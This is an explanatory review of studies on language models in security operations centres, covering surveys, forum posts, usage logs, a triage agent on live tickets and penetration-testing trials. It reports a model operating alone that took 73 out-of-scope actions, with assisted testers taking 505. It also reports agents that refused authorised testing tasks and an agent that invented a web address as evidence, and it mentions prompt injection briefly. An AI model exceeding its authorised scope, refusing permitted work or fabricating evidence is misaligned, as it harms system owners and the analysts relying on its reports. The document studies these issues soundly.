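Participants tended to rate report writing and summarising threat intelligence as valuable and feasible. Analysts find reports tedious to write, and they can fairly easily catch mistakes in drafts of their own reports. At the time of the interview, one engineer's SOC was still testing a model for this work and was unsure whether the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the model had gone into regular use.

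Participants doubted that models could monitor logs and raise alarms by themselves. They wanted alarms to follow fixed rules, so that the same event always produces the same result. Some also pointed out that a security operations center generates far more log data than it could afford to process with a model.

Participants in the study by Thurner and colleagues considered a triage assistant feasible and valuable, especially if it could compare each alert with past ones. Most rejected a model that closes alerts without a person checking. Their views on triage were more mixed than the study's conclusion that practitioners see incident analysis as not yet feasible.

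Participants' most common concern was that models don't know the organisation. One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft, when they were the company's scheduled backups. Several participants also expected models to fail against skilled attackers who use tools nobody has seen before. Others worried about who would be accountable if a model dismissed an alert and ransomware followed. A customer would want to know, and participants couldn't say whether it would be the analyst, the manager or the vendor.

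About half of the participants blamed unreliable answers mainly on missing context, and some faulted the SOC for not giving the model the right data. Customers often own security products that don't work well together, which makes it hard to collect the data in one place. If missing context is the main problem, a SOC could get much better results by connecting an existing model to the SOC's own records. But no participant reported having a triage tool enriched with historical data, so the idea remained untested among them. Thurner and colleagues also caution that SOC staff may misjudge why a model fails. One engineer who used models daily admitted not really knowing what they do in the background.

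Participants often recommended safeguards they didn't use. Almost all of them mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, but only one described using it. Almost all said that running models on the organisation's own computers would largely prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their security operations centre.

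### From false alarms to missed attacks

Earlier research on security operations centers found that false alarms were a major source of stress and wasted time. Thurner and colleagues' participants worried more that a model would dismiss a real attack without anyone noticing. One security chief described a shift from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

Participants worried less about the model's error rate than about how people behave when they use it. One manager said that staff find a model works in daily life, so they start to trust it at work. In this account, someone then skips a check because that is easier, and after enough repetitions the model is in effect making the decisions. Participants said that time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and the persuasive tone of wrong answers can speed this up. A few admitted that they themselves didn't always check a model's output.

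Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. However, the interviewer had introduced it as one of five risks, with a definition that already mentioned reduced human oversight, which may have raised its rating. Participants brought up attacks on the models themselves without being asked, so this worry was more clearly their own. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The published quotations describe habits and fears rather than particular attacks that a team missed because of a model.

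Most participants wanted models to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks, and to leave the final check to people. That would reduce missed attacks at first, but it would also give analysts more alerts to check, and a heavy workload is one reason participants gave for trusting models too much. The benefit therefore depends on how many extra alerts the model sends. Explanations could also lead to too much trust. Many participants wanted to see the model's reasoning and sources, but one engineer had noticed that models can give plausible reasons for wrong answers.

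Participants also disagreed about who benefits most. Many thought models helped junior staff, while some said that only experts can reliably spot the errors. Both could be true, in which case junior staff would benefit most from models but be least able to catch their mistakes.

### What practitioners write on Reddit

Forum posts show what people discuss when no researcher is questioning them. Nath and colleagues searched nine cybersecurity forums and analysed 892 relevant posts from 76 threads, covering December 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 863 came from one forum, r/cybersecurity.

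Of the 410 posts that mentioned tools, 248 referred to general-purpose models, 180 referred to products made for security, and some referred to both. ChatGPT appeared in 90 posts, Microsoft's Security Copilot in 40 and Microsoft's general Copilot in 30. Posters named 30 security products, half of them only once. General-purpose models lead partly because that category includes posts that said only "LLMs" or "generative AI".

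A total of 325 posts discussed uses, and some mentioned several. The last two columns count only posts that also mentioned a kind of tool.

| Use | Posts | With a general-purpose tool | With a security product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and incident response | 139 | 30 | 44 |
| Writing scripts and database queries | 88 | 51 | 6 |
| Reports and documentation | 84 | 43 | 5 |
| Threat analysis | 54 | 16 | 12 |
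| Explaining and finding information | 53 | 31 | 4 |
| Training, compliance and other | 18 | 9 | 2 |

People discussed triage and incident response most, but among posts describing uses already adopted, 18% were about triage and incident response, compared with 28% about scripts and queries and 26% about reports. Managers also asked about products marketed as automating the work of junior analysts. Counting mentions of a use would therefore overstate how many teams have adopted it.

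The posters gave models three degrees of autonomy. Most often, an analyst kept control of the investigation and used the model to suggest explanations or connect pieces of evidence. In other teams, the model did the first round of triage and a person approved its decisions. One of these teams, however, let the model handle frequent, low-impact alerts and pass on only the unusual ones. Only five posts described full automation of a whole class of tasks. In one, a self-described security chief said the organisation's system could disconnect computers and disable accounts by itself.

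Posters were positive about what models can do and how fast they are, and negative about almost everything else.

| Topic | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

People tend to bring up reliability when something has gone wrong, so the figures for reliability don't mean that 95% of users find models unreliable. Someone whose tool worked well is more likely to write about the hours it saved than to report that it didn't invent evidence. Across all six topics, the table has 248 positive entries and 279 negative ones, so opinion was fairly evenly divided.

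In 31 posts, people worried about colleagues pasting confidential data into a public model, and 25 posts mentioned hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One person asked a model about malware with a made-up name and received a description of it. Opinions of Security Copilot were especially negative, with 25 negative posts and 8 positive ones. One poster said that even light use of it could cost as much as a full-time employee.

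Reports of time saved varied widely. A senior analyst wrote that a model had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to less than two, a reduction of about 96%. Another poster said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its model as dealing with incidents. By comparison, the Cloud Security Alliance's trial found a 61% time saving on one alert. Even if the senior analyst's figure is accurate, the work itself may not have become 20 times faster, because the average may include the time alerts spent waiting for someone to look at them.

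Eighteen posts also credited models with reducing false alarms. This is compatible with the interviewees' fear of missed attacks, because a model that dismisses more alerts can both reduce false alarms and miss more attacks. Analysts notice immediately when false alarms fall, but they may learn of a missed attack months later or never. Their satisfaction with having fewer alerts is therefore weak evidence that the model is dismissing the right ones.

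Nath and colleagues also found that 27% of the posts discussing adoption between November 2023 and September 2024 described active use, rising to 58% over the following eleven months. The first figure comes from only 26 posts and the second from 312, so the increase is probably real but its size is uncertain. The share of posts from people who had decided against using models stayed roughly the same. Some of these people had tried a product and found it too expensive or not effective enough, and others thought ordinary automation already did the job.

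### What has changed since 2024

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, interviewed 27 security professionals, mostly senior managers, about AI tools in general. For each of their own tasks, participants chose how much autonomy an AI tool should have, on a five-level scale from only supporting a person's decision to acting entirely independently. They found the choice difficult, and weighed their trust in the tool, the type of task, and the possible benefits and risks.

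All three studies found that people are more willing to hand over preparation than final decisions. Their agreement strengthens the finding somewhat because they reached different people in different ways. Roch and colleagues spoke mostly to senior managers, Thurner and colleagues included analysts and engineers, and the Reddit posters wrote without being asked by a researcher. The query logs that Singh and colleagues collected for *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) are also consistent with this finding, since most of the queries were short questions about technical data or requests for help with writing.

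The studies differ on which tasks suit AI. Roch and colleagues' participants wanted AI to monitor large amounts of data and flag anything unusual, while people handled communication with colleagues and customers. In the newer interviews, participants doubted that language models could monitor logs but already used them to draft reports and messages.

Much of this difference probably arises because participants had different kinds of AI in mind. Older machine-learning tools process large volumes of numerical data efficiently, while language models are good at writing. The earlier participants may also have been thinking of communication that depends on relationships, such as persuading a board to spend money. A model that drafts the slides doesn't replace those relationships. The two studies therefore don't show that professionals changed their minds.

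The studies also suggest that some obstacles have little to do with the quality of the model. Slavova and Zhauniarovich identified mistrust and ineffective feedback mechanisms as barriers to adopting AI security tools. In the Reddit study, ten posts described employers restricting public models, mostly to protect confidential data. In Europe, Thurner and colleagues' participants disagreed about the law. One analyst was convinced that there were no regulations, while an engineer thought regulation would prevent automation altogether. Either belief could affect what a SOC buys.

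Opinion surveys cover more people in less depth. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 78% were actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy and that 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. The figures a year earlier were 50% and 45%, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2026), a news item from an accountants' association.

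The rise in complaints doesn't show that the tools got worse, because more people were using them and could see them fail. Use rose by 28 percentage points and complaints by 18. Teams may also have started giving AI harder tasks.

### How much weight these reports can bear

Volunteers for a study of language models are probably more interested in them than the average analyst, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample is also mostly Western European and includes only four women. Reddit users may follow new technology more closely than their colleagues do, so Nath and colleagues suggest treating the discussions as an upper bound on awareness of these tools. The SANS survey is large, but it could be just as unrepresentative if the same kind of people chose to answer.

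The interviewers checked participants' jobs on LinkedIn. This isn't possible for anonymous posters, so a post that praises a product could come from someone who sells it. This matters most for products with few mentions. For example, all four opinions about Intezer and all three about Dropzone AI were positive.

The Reddit study's statistical tests also make the results look more precise than they are. The tests treat posts as independent, but people in a thread respond to one another, and the same person can post several times. One of the 76 threads had 193 posts, so a single long thread could noticeably change the totals.

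Interview participants may also describe uses they have only imagined. Thurner and colleagues labelled each claim as based on experience or envisioned, a more careful approach than most studies take. But their summary tables mark a finding as experience-based if even one participant has experienced it, so a problem mentioned by ten people looks the same whether one of them has encountered it or all ten have. The reviewers who accepted the study for a 2027 security conference raised this concern.

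The answers also cover several generations of models. The first Reddit posts date from a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the last ones predate every model released in 2026. The interviews took place over 16 months, and the published results combine them. Over roughly the same period, the best models in AISI's hacking tests went from failing every expert-level task to usually succeeding. Defensive skills may have improved at a different pace, but a participant in January 2025 and one in April 2026 were clearly judging different technology. Some participants called unscrambling deliberately obscured malicious code an "unsolvable problem" for language models. This is a useful record of their expectations but a poor guide to what models can do now.

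Complaints about the organisation should stay relevant for longer than complaints about the models, because a better model won't connect a customer's incompatible security products or decide who is accountable for a missed attack.

Interviews also reveal reasons and constraints that no benchmark score contains. If the manager's story about nightly backups is true, it shows that a model can fail because it lacks ordinary knowledge about a company, even if the manager isn't typical. The same applies to the security chief who said that employees had forwarded company data to private email accounts so that they could put it into ChatGPT. A test of the model alone could not reveal that behavior, and a company that simply blocks ChatGPT might make it more common.

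When people admit that they skip checks or that their staff evade the rules, their statements are more credible than claims that a team always reviews the model's output, which is what a responsible team is supposed to say. People have little reason to invent such admissions and some reason to hide the behaviour, so the admissions probably understate how common it is.

### Can models answer the surveys instead?

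SOC staff are busy and often can't discuss their work, so researchers struggle to recruit them. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested whether language models could fill in questionnaires in place of SOC staff. They used six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and two small versions of Llama, and ran each one ten times to see whether its answers were stable.

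In the first test, six SOC professionals answered a survey about AI in their workplace. The researchers gave each model background details about these people, such as their role and industry, and asked it to answer as each of them would. The models' answers rarely matched the professionals' answers. The professionals disagreed with one another a good deal, while the models tended to give moderate answers that resembled general advice on best practice.

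This was a demanding test. Some questions asked for facts about a particular workplace, such as how many alerts it received each day, which no outsider could work out from a job title and an industry. The measure of agreement may also be too strict. The researchers estimated that random answers to single-choice questions would show no agreement, but two people choosing at random from four options would agree about a quarter of the time.

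The second test was fairer because the models had to predict only the overall results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners. Their predictions roughly matched the real results but gave too much weight to rare answers. Suppose that 60% of real respondents choose one answer, 38% choose another and 2% choose a third, while a model predicts 55%, 33% and 12%. One of the study's measures, chi-square divergence, divides each squared difference by the real share and adds up the results. The total in this example is about 0.51, of which the third answer contributes 0.50. If the third answer were "our model disables accounts without asking anyone", the prediction would make a risky practice look six times as common as it is.

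The third test measured how well the models could reproduce the results of the SANS Institute's SOC surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. Their predictions were stable from run to run but didn't follow changes in practitioners' answers over the years. The predictions were no more accurate for surveys published before a model's training data ended than for later ones, so the models had apparently not memorised the results.

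Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that models can help researchers try out a questionnaire or come up with hypotheses, but can't replace the experts. The newest models in the study date from well before 2026, so the evidence is weaker for newer ones. Newer models may be better at predicting common opinions, but they couldn't know how many alerts a particular SOC received last week, or whether its analysts have stopped checking the model's work, unless someone there told them.

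## What do researchers see inside working security teams?

Researchers who study security analysts at work have found that the analysts mostly ask chatbots to explain technical text or improve their writing. At one university, analysts had an agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports. Once they could check its evidence quickly, they usually kept much of its draft in the report they filed. It is less clear how often the models were right, because three recent field studies examined how analysts used a model but didn't score its answers for accuracy.

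### Logs and fieldwork

A usage log records what people typed into a model and what it replied, including things they might forget or not think worth mentioning to an interviewer. In the log behind *LLMs in the SOC*, for example, some of the longer conversations seem to have been about analysts' own CVs or performance reviews. But a log doesn't show why someone asked a question or what they did with the answer.

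Participant observation, in which the researcher joins the team, does the same work and takes notes, fills some of these gaps. While working as analysts at a multinational company, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues noticed that analysts who couldn't write a good enough log search in a reasonable time would contact the employee concerned and wait for an answer (*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, 2026). A slow reply could force the analysts to lock an account over a false alarm. An interviewer who asked how the team investigates alerts might have heard only the official procedure.

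Evidence from working security operations centers (SOCs) is scarce because fieldwork is slow and a SOC has to trust researchers before it lets them in. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* covers 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts, and only a small subset tested anything in live operations.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Singh and colleagues studied analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems. The data came from eSentire's security operations centres (SOCs) in Ireland and Canada, according to CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that led the research. Between May 2023 and March 2024, analysts who volunteered could ask GPT-4 questions through a web page. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

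About 31% of the 3,090 queries were about commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Analysts often pasted in a command found during an investigation and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as "make this better", and 11% concerned code and search patterns. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) used software to sort what appears to be the same log by topic and estimated that about 40% of use was for understanding complex strings of text. That is close to the combined share for commands and code.

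About seven in ten conversations consisted of a single query. These standalone queries made up 41% of all queries, and the rest were spread across 532 longer conversations. Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in mid-2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, but a few heavy users accounted for much of it. One analyst sent roughly 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users.

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and context but made the decisions themselves. This fits what SOC staff have told interviewers, but the 4% probably understates the model's influence. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next, so analysts could get an opinion without asking for one. A verdict was also less useful in this set-up because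 the model couldn't look up anything else about the alert.

The log contains some hints about why people stopped using GPT-4. Of 13 analysts who used it for only a month or two, nine showed no sign of frustration. One of the others stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. The researchers would have to ask these analysts to be sure why they stopped. CSIRO plans a follow-up that compares two years of log data with analysts' own accounts.

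The analysts kept using GPT-4, which suggests that they found it helpful, although some may have just been trying out something new. Singh and colleagues did not grade the model's answers or measure whether investigations became faster or more accurate.

### Building tools with a company's analysts

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* gives a fuller account of the project by Hahn and colleagues, which ran for six months in 2025. Two doctoral researchers joined a company's security team and built tools with its staff. The 18 participants included analysts, the SOC's director and the company's security chief. Everyone worked remotely, so the researchers observed through video calls, shared screens and messages. At first they relied on an insider to vouch for them, and mentioning this person's name was often enough to get a request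 approved.

The team chose three tasks that took a lot of time and involved scattered data:

- **Root cause analysis** means working out how an incident happened. The tool turned alerts and logs into a structured report, with instructions to say when information was missing.
- **Query building** means writing log searches in the monitoring product's own language.
- **Asset discovery** in this SOC meant finding computers that had stopped reporting to the monitoring product, then writing to their owners.

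Although nobody had asked for the query builder, the researchers saw the need for one when they had to write searches themselves. The product's vendor had released its own AI query builder, but that tool lacked access to some of the company's data and mostly produced searches like those in the public documentation.

The researchers' first version had much the same problem. They had given it examples from the vendor's website and only one from a real investigation. Its searches often used generic or invented values instead of details from the alert. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work.

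The researchers improved the tool by adding a separate box where analysts could paste log data and by asking the analysts for examples of searches they had used. The analysts were willing, but too busy to write many until the SOC's director required it. Afterward, analysts reported using the tool more often and finding it less disruptive. One said it seemed better than the vendor's.

For asset discovery, the model could save much time only if it fetched data from internal systems by itself. The company's AI governance team did not approve this, even after further discussions, so analysts had to supply the data by hand. The model was also slow because it ran on part of a single graphics processor. Neither problem would show up in a benchmark of the model's ability to summarise such data.

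The staff seem to have come to accept the tools because the tools used examples from their own work, the researchers responded to complaints, and the models ran within the company's infrastructure, so analysts could give them alerts that they weren't allowed to paste into ChatGPT. One participant had never seen outsiders work with the team to build tools that suited its needs. A new recruit said they regularly started investigations with the root cause tool.

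There is little evidence that analysts kept using the tools long term. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they contacted said the tools were still in use. Hahn and colleagues judged the tools mainly by analysts' feedback, although they cite earlier research suggesting that people's reports of their own security behaviour can be unreliable when tasks are complex. The analysts may also have been generous in their feedback because the researchers had spent months helping them.

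### An agent on live tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, describes a study in which two doctoral researchers worked for about 14 months in a large university's security operations center (SOC), where most of the analysts were students. While there, they built an agent to investigate tickets, the case files that analysts open for alerts. When an analyst gives the agent a ticket number, it checks whether the outside address in the alert has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the computer that contacted that address, and tries to identify the computer's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and the evidence. The agent has read-only access to the SOC's systems.

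The researchers first used the agent themselves, then offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months of the study. For 108 tickets dated from late April to the end of July 2026, they compared the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

Analysts used all of the agent's draft on 35 tickets, some of it on 63, and none on 10. The headline finding that they reused the agent's work more than 90% of the time is based on these counts. They tended either to keep nearly all of a draft or to rewrite most of it. However, their final verdict matched the agent's on only 72 tickets (67%), and they kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). They often kept the investigation but deleted the action the agent had proposed.

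### Evidence they could check, instructions they could edit

In the agent's first four weeks, the analysts tried it on only three tickets. It reported the results of its lookups as text, and even when the text was correct, analysts couldn't tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the lookup. One analyst insisted on repeating the lookups, which removed most of the benefit of using the agent.

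In late May, the researchers added screenshots of the web pages and log searches behind each result. Analysts already included such screenshots in their own reports. Ordinary software captured the images and the model handled only text, so the model couldn't have made them up. Analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 90% of the next 105 tickets. By the last four weeks of tracking, they were using the agent on about 48% of the SOC's tickets.

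This fits research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone. But a screenshot proves only that a result is genuine, not that the agent looked in the right place. One analyst noticed that a screenshot showed no results because the agent had searched only one kind of log. Someone in a hurry might have concluded that nothing had happened.

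Analysts could also edit the agent's standing instructions, which set the order of its checks, when it should drop a line of inquiry, and how it should lay out the report. Banstola and colleagues measured how similar each draft was to the final report, from 0% to 100%. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and computers.

| Instructions | Tickets | Median similarity |
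|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a revised layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Personal instructions probably made the drafts more useful, but the comparison isn't controlled, and analysts who wrote their own may have liked the agent more to begin with. Personal instructions can also copy an analyst's blind spots. If an analyst never checks a certain log, an agent that follows the same routine won't check it either.

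Analysts rarely corrected the agent in conversation. They sent a follow-up message on 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format.

### How much time did it save?

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of the time they spent on a ticket. Nobody had timed the analysts' work without it, so the comparison depends on their own estimates.

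| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Estimated time by hand | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

A3's figures support a substantial time saving. A2's are consistent with saving anywhere from almost no time to about half of it. A5's estimate of a 10-minute saving makes sense only for complex tickets, because routine ones take 8 minutes by hand.

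The measured times include interruptions, so they are longer than the work itself took and may make the time saved look smaller than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and if they picked easy ones, the agent would look faster than it is.

The two researchers had earlier timed themselves on eight tickets, doing each one both by hand and with the agent. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) reports that the agent cut the time by about 40%. The order made a big difference, because they already knew the case when they repeated a ticket. The agent cut the time by 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first, but by only 4% on the four they did with the agent first.

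Comparing only the first attempt at each ticket is fairer. Those attempts took an average of about 16 minutes by hand and 10 minutes with the agent, or 37% less time. That is close to the published figure, but the four tickets done by hand were different from the four done with the agent. The people being timed had also built the agent, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

### Reuse and correctness

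A high rate of reuse shows that analysts found the agent's text acceptable, but the text could still be wrong. Similarity scores are a poor measure of accuracy because they can rise when a report is better arranged. The typical score was 24 points higher with the revised default instructions, which changed the report's layout but not the investigation. The tickets were also different, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

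Comparing verdicts is more informative. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 34 of the agent's verdicts to something less serious and only 2 to something more serious. They never overturned any of its 38 benign verdicts. The agent may have been right all 38 times, but if it and the analyst had both missed a real attack, the ticket would show the same agreement. SOC staff told interviewers that they feared missing a real attack more than any other mistake.

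The analysts had also read the agent's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement isn't an independent check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An analyst can file a benign draft quickly, but to overturn it they have to find something the agent missed.

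Disagreement doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, either. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved alerts about the same service, which makes a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers sometimes use it, but so do students, and the analysts knew that it was common on campus. They were probably right in most cases, but assuming that these alerts are harmless would also dismiss the rare one caused by an intruder. When analysts closed the 26 tickets, they deleted the agent's statement of doubt, so anyone who later reads only the final report won't know that the agent was uncertain.

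The agent classified seven cases as malicious that the analyst classified as benign. Banstola and colleagues judged that the agent had clearly made a mistake in one, where the alert linked to information about a piece of malware and the agent wrote as though that malware had been on the computer. They thought the other six could reasonably be classified either way. The researchers had built the agent themselves, so an outside judge would have been more convincing.

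The researchers also checked whether the drafts cited evidence that the agent's tools had never returned. They found one case, an invented web address, which the analyst had caught by asking where it came from, so invention seems to have been rare. But an agent can report every lookup faithfully and still draw the wrong conclusion. During the researchers' earlier test, the agent classified a web request as an attack and recommended isolating a server. When told to examine the actual traffic, it found that the request was for an ordinary image whose filename resembled part of an attack.

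Banstola and colleagues think their results ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. Some evidence supports this, since analysts changed verdicts they disagreed with and added their own screenshots to 51 tickets. But the researchers had offered the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, so that fewer mistakes would get through. Those analysts also used it at their own risk, because the SOC had not officially adopted it. They may become less careful as the agent becomes routine. Near the end of the study, A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). The new recruit who started investigations with the root cause tool at Hahn and colleagues' company would also have had less experience for checking its output.

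Banstola and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy by having independent analysts redo some of the tickets. This would work best if the analysts couldn't see the agent's draft. Ruling out a serious problem would also take many more tickets, because even if the analysts confirmed all 38 benign verdicts, the agent's true error rate on such verdicts could still be as high as about 9%.

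## What happens when people and models are measured on the same work?

In a 2026 trial, people who tested a company-style network with a model's help reported nearly three times as many valid weaknesses as people without one, but they were also much more likely to test systems they weren't authorized to test. Other studies found less even benefits, including one in which beginners gained a lot and experts almost nothing. Models working alone have improved quickly, and by late 2026 three matched skilled people on two small tasks.

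### Two designs

Some studies give people and a model the same task and compare their scores. Others compare people who have a model with people who don't. Only the second kind measures uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance.

Suppose a tester scores 40 alone and a model scores 60 alone. Together they might score 80 if each finds things the other misses, or 45 if the tester ignores most of the model's suggestions. The solo scores are compatible with either result, because they show whether the model could do the work in the tester's place, not how well the two would do together.

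Uplift is hard to measure because people remember a task when they attempt it a second time. Yu and colleagues randomly gave the model to one person in each matched pair. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave each participant two different tasks and randomly chose which one they could use a model for.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study with a weaker design. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and Llama 3 405B. Because everyone had the model only in the second hour, an improvement could come from practice, and tiredness could hide a real benefit.

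### Professionals and agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with AI agents on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They tested six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to other models, which can work in parallel, and a separate step tries to reproduce each finding before it is submitted.

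Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how difficult the flaw was to detect and exploit. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned no exploitation points and lost a fifth of their value. A flaw rated 5 for detection and 5 for exploitation would therefore earn 10 difficulty points if exploited and 4 if only confirmed.

| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Submissions that were valid | Score |
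|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled while it was still mapping the network.

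The order near the top depends on scoring difficulty as well as severity. On severity points alone, the winner would have come fourth and ARTEMIS would still have been second. The winner had also done a lot of groundwork before getting access to the test computer.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour to run, close to the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. Neither figure includes the time of the researcher who watched the agent throughout, ready to stop it, or of the IT employee who monitored the network.

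ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers refused to load its page.

The scaffold made a large difference on this network. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. But on the Cybench puzzles, it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attribute to chance. A puzzle benchmark would therefore not have shown most of what ARTEMIS adds, which is mainly the ability to keep a long, branching job organised.

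These rankings are out of date for current agents. All the models were from 2025, and even a fairly cheap 2026 model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, has since solved far more of the Cybench puzzles. The conditions were easier than in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The study included only ten professionals and ran each agent once, so small differences in rank mean little.

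### Penetration testers with and without a model

Yu and colleagues first surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, typically about three years. In the previous year, 95% had used a language model for this work. Of those users, 54% relied mainly on a general coding agent and 9% on a chatbot. The respondents volunteered through security communities and personal contacts, and 96% of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, so adoption elsewhere may differ.

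Of the 159 users, 60 mainly set a goal and limits and let the model plan and carry out the steps, but 46 of those 60 still have to intervene. Even if models could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep a person involved, most often to control risk.

In the eight-hour trial, the 20 pairs were matched mainly by experience. Everyone had the same limits on what they could test and a separate copy of the network, which had an internet-facing zone and three internal networks behind it. The assisted group used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model was not one of the strongest of late 2026, but it did not often refuse to help with authorised attacks.

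The researchers checked each reported finding against recordings of the work. Two experts then rated its severity, and a third reviewed disagreements. A critical finding, such as complete control of a machine, earned 8 points. High, medium, low and informational findings earned 5, 3, 2 and 1. The experts rated each distinct finding once, so it earned the same points whichever group reported it.

| Result | Without a model (20 people) | With a model (20 people) | Model alone (1 run) |
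|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average number of systems with a finding | 2.55 | 5.70 | – |
| Had a finding on an internal system | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Tested something out of scope | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |
| Out-of-scope actions in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

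The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 2,500 trials. The model added serious findings as well as trivial ones. People with the model averaged 9.4 high or critical findings, compared with 4.1 for people without it.

However, the best individual score came from someone without a model. The people who got into the internal networks did about equally well in both groups, with findings on around eight systems each. But the three who got in without a model were probably unusually skilled, so a model may still help once a tester is inside.

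The unassisted group reported 16 distinct findings that the assisted group missed, one of them critical, while the assisted group reported 58 that the unassisted group missed. The overall total was 128, which implies that the model working alone found 8 that no participant reported.

Using the same model also led most testers to take the same route. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal networks, 12 got in through the same web application. Two of the three unassisted testers got in through a network gateway, which worked for nobody in the assisted group. A company that hires several testers for their different perspectives may therefore get less variety than it expects if they all use the same model.

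### What the testers added

The model alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it never got past the outer zone. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together can go deeper than either usually does alone.

The numbers are weak support for the claim about the model because it had only one solo run. Even if the model could get inside 65% of the time, as the assisted testers did, a single run would fail about one time in three. More solo runs would show whether the testers were necessary.

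The records of the work are more persuasive. On its own, the model kept investigating one web application, where it found many weaknesses but no way further in. One tester working with the model saw that it was making no progress on the same application and told it to switch to another, which gave access to the internal network. When another tester's model reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to look more widely, and it got in. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped without getting past the outer zone.

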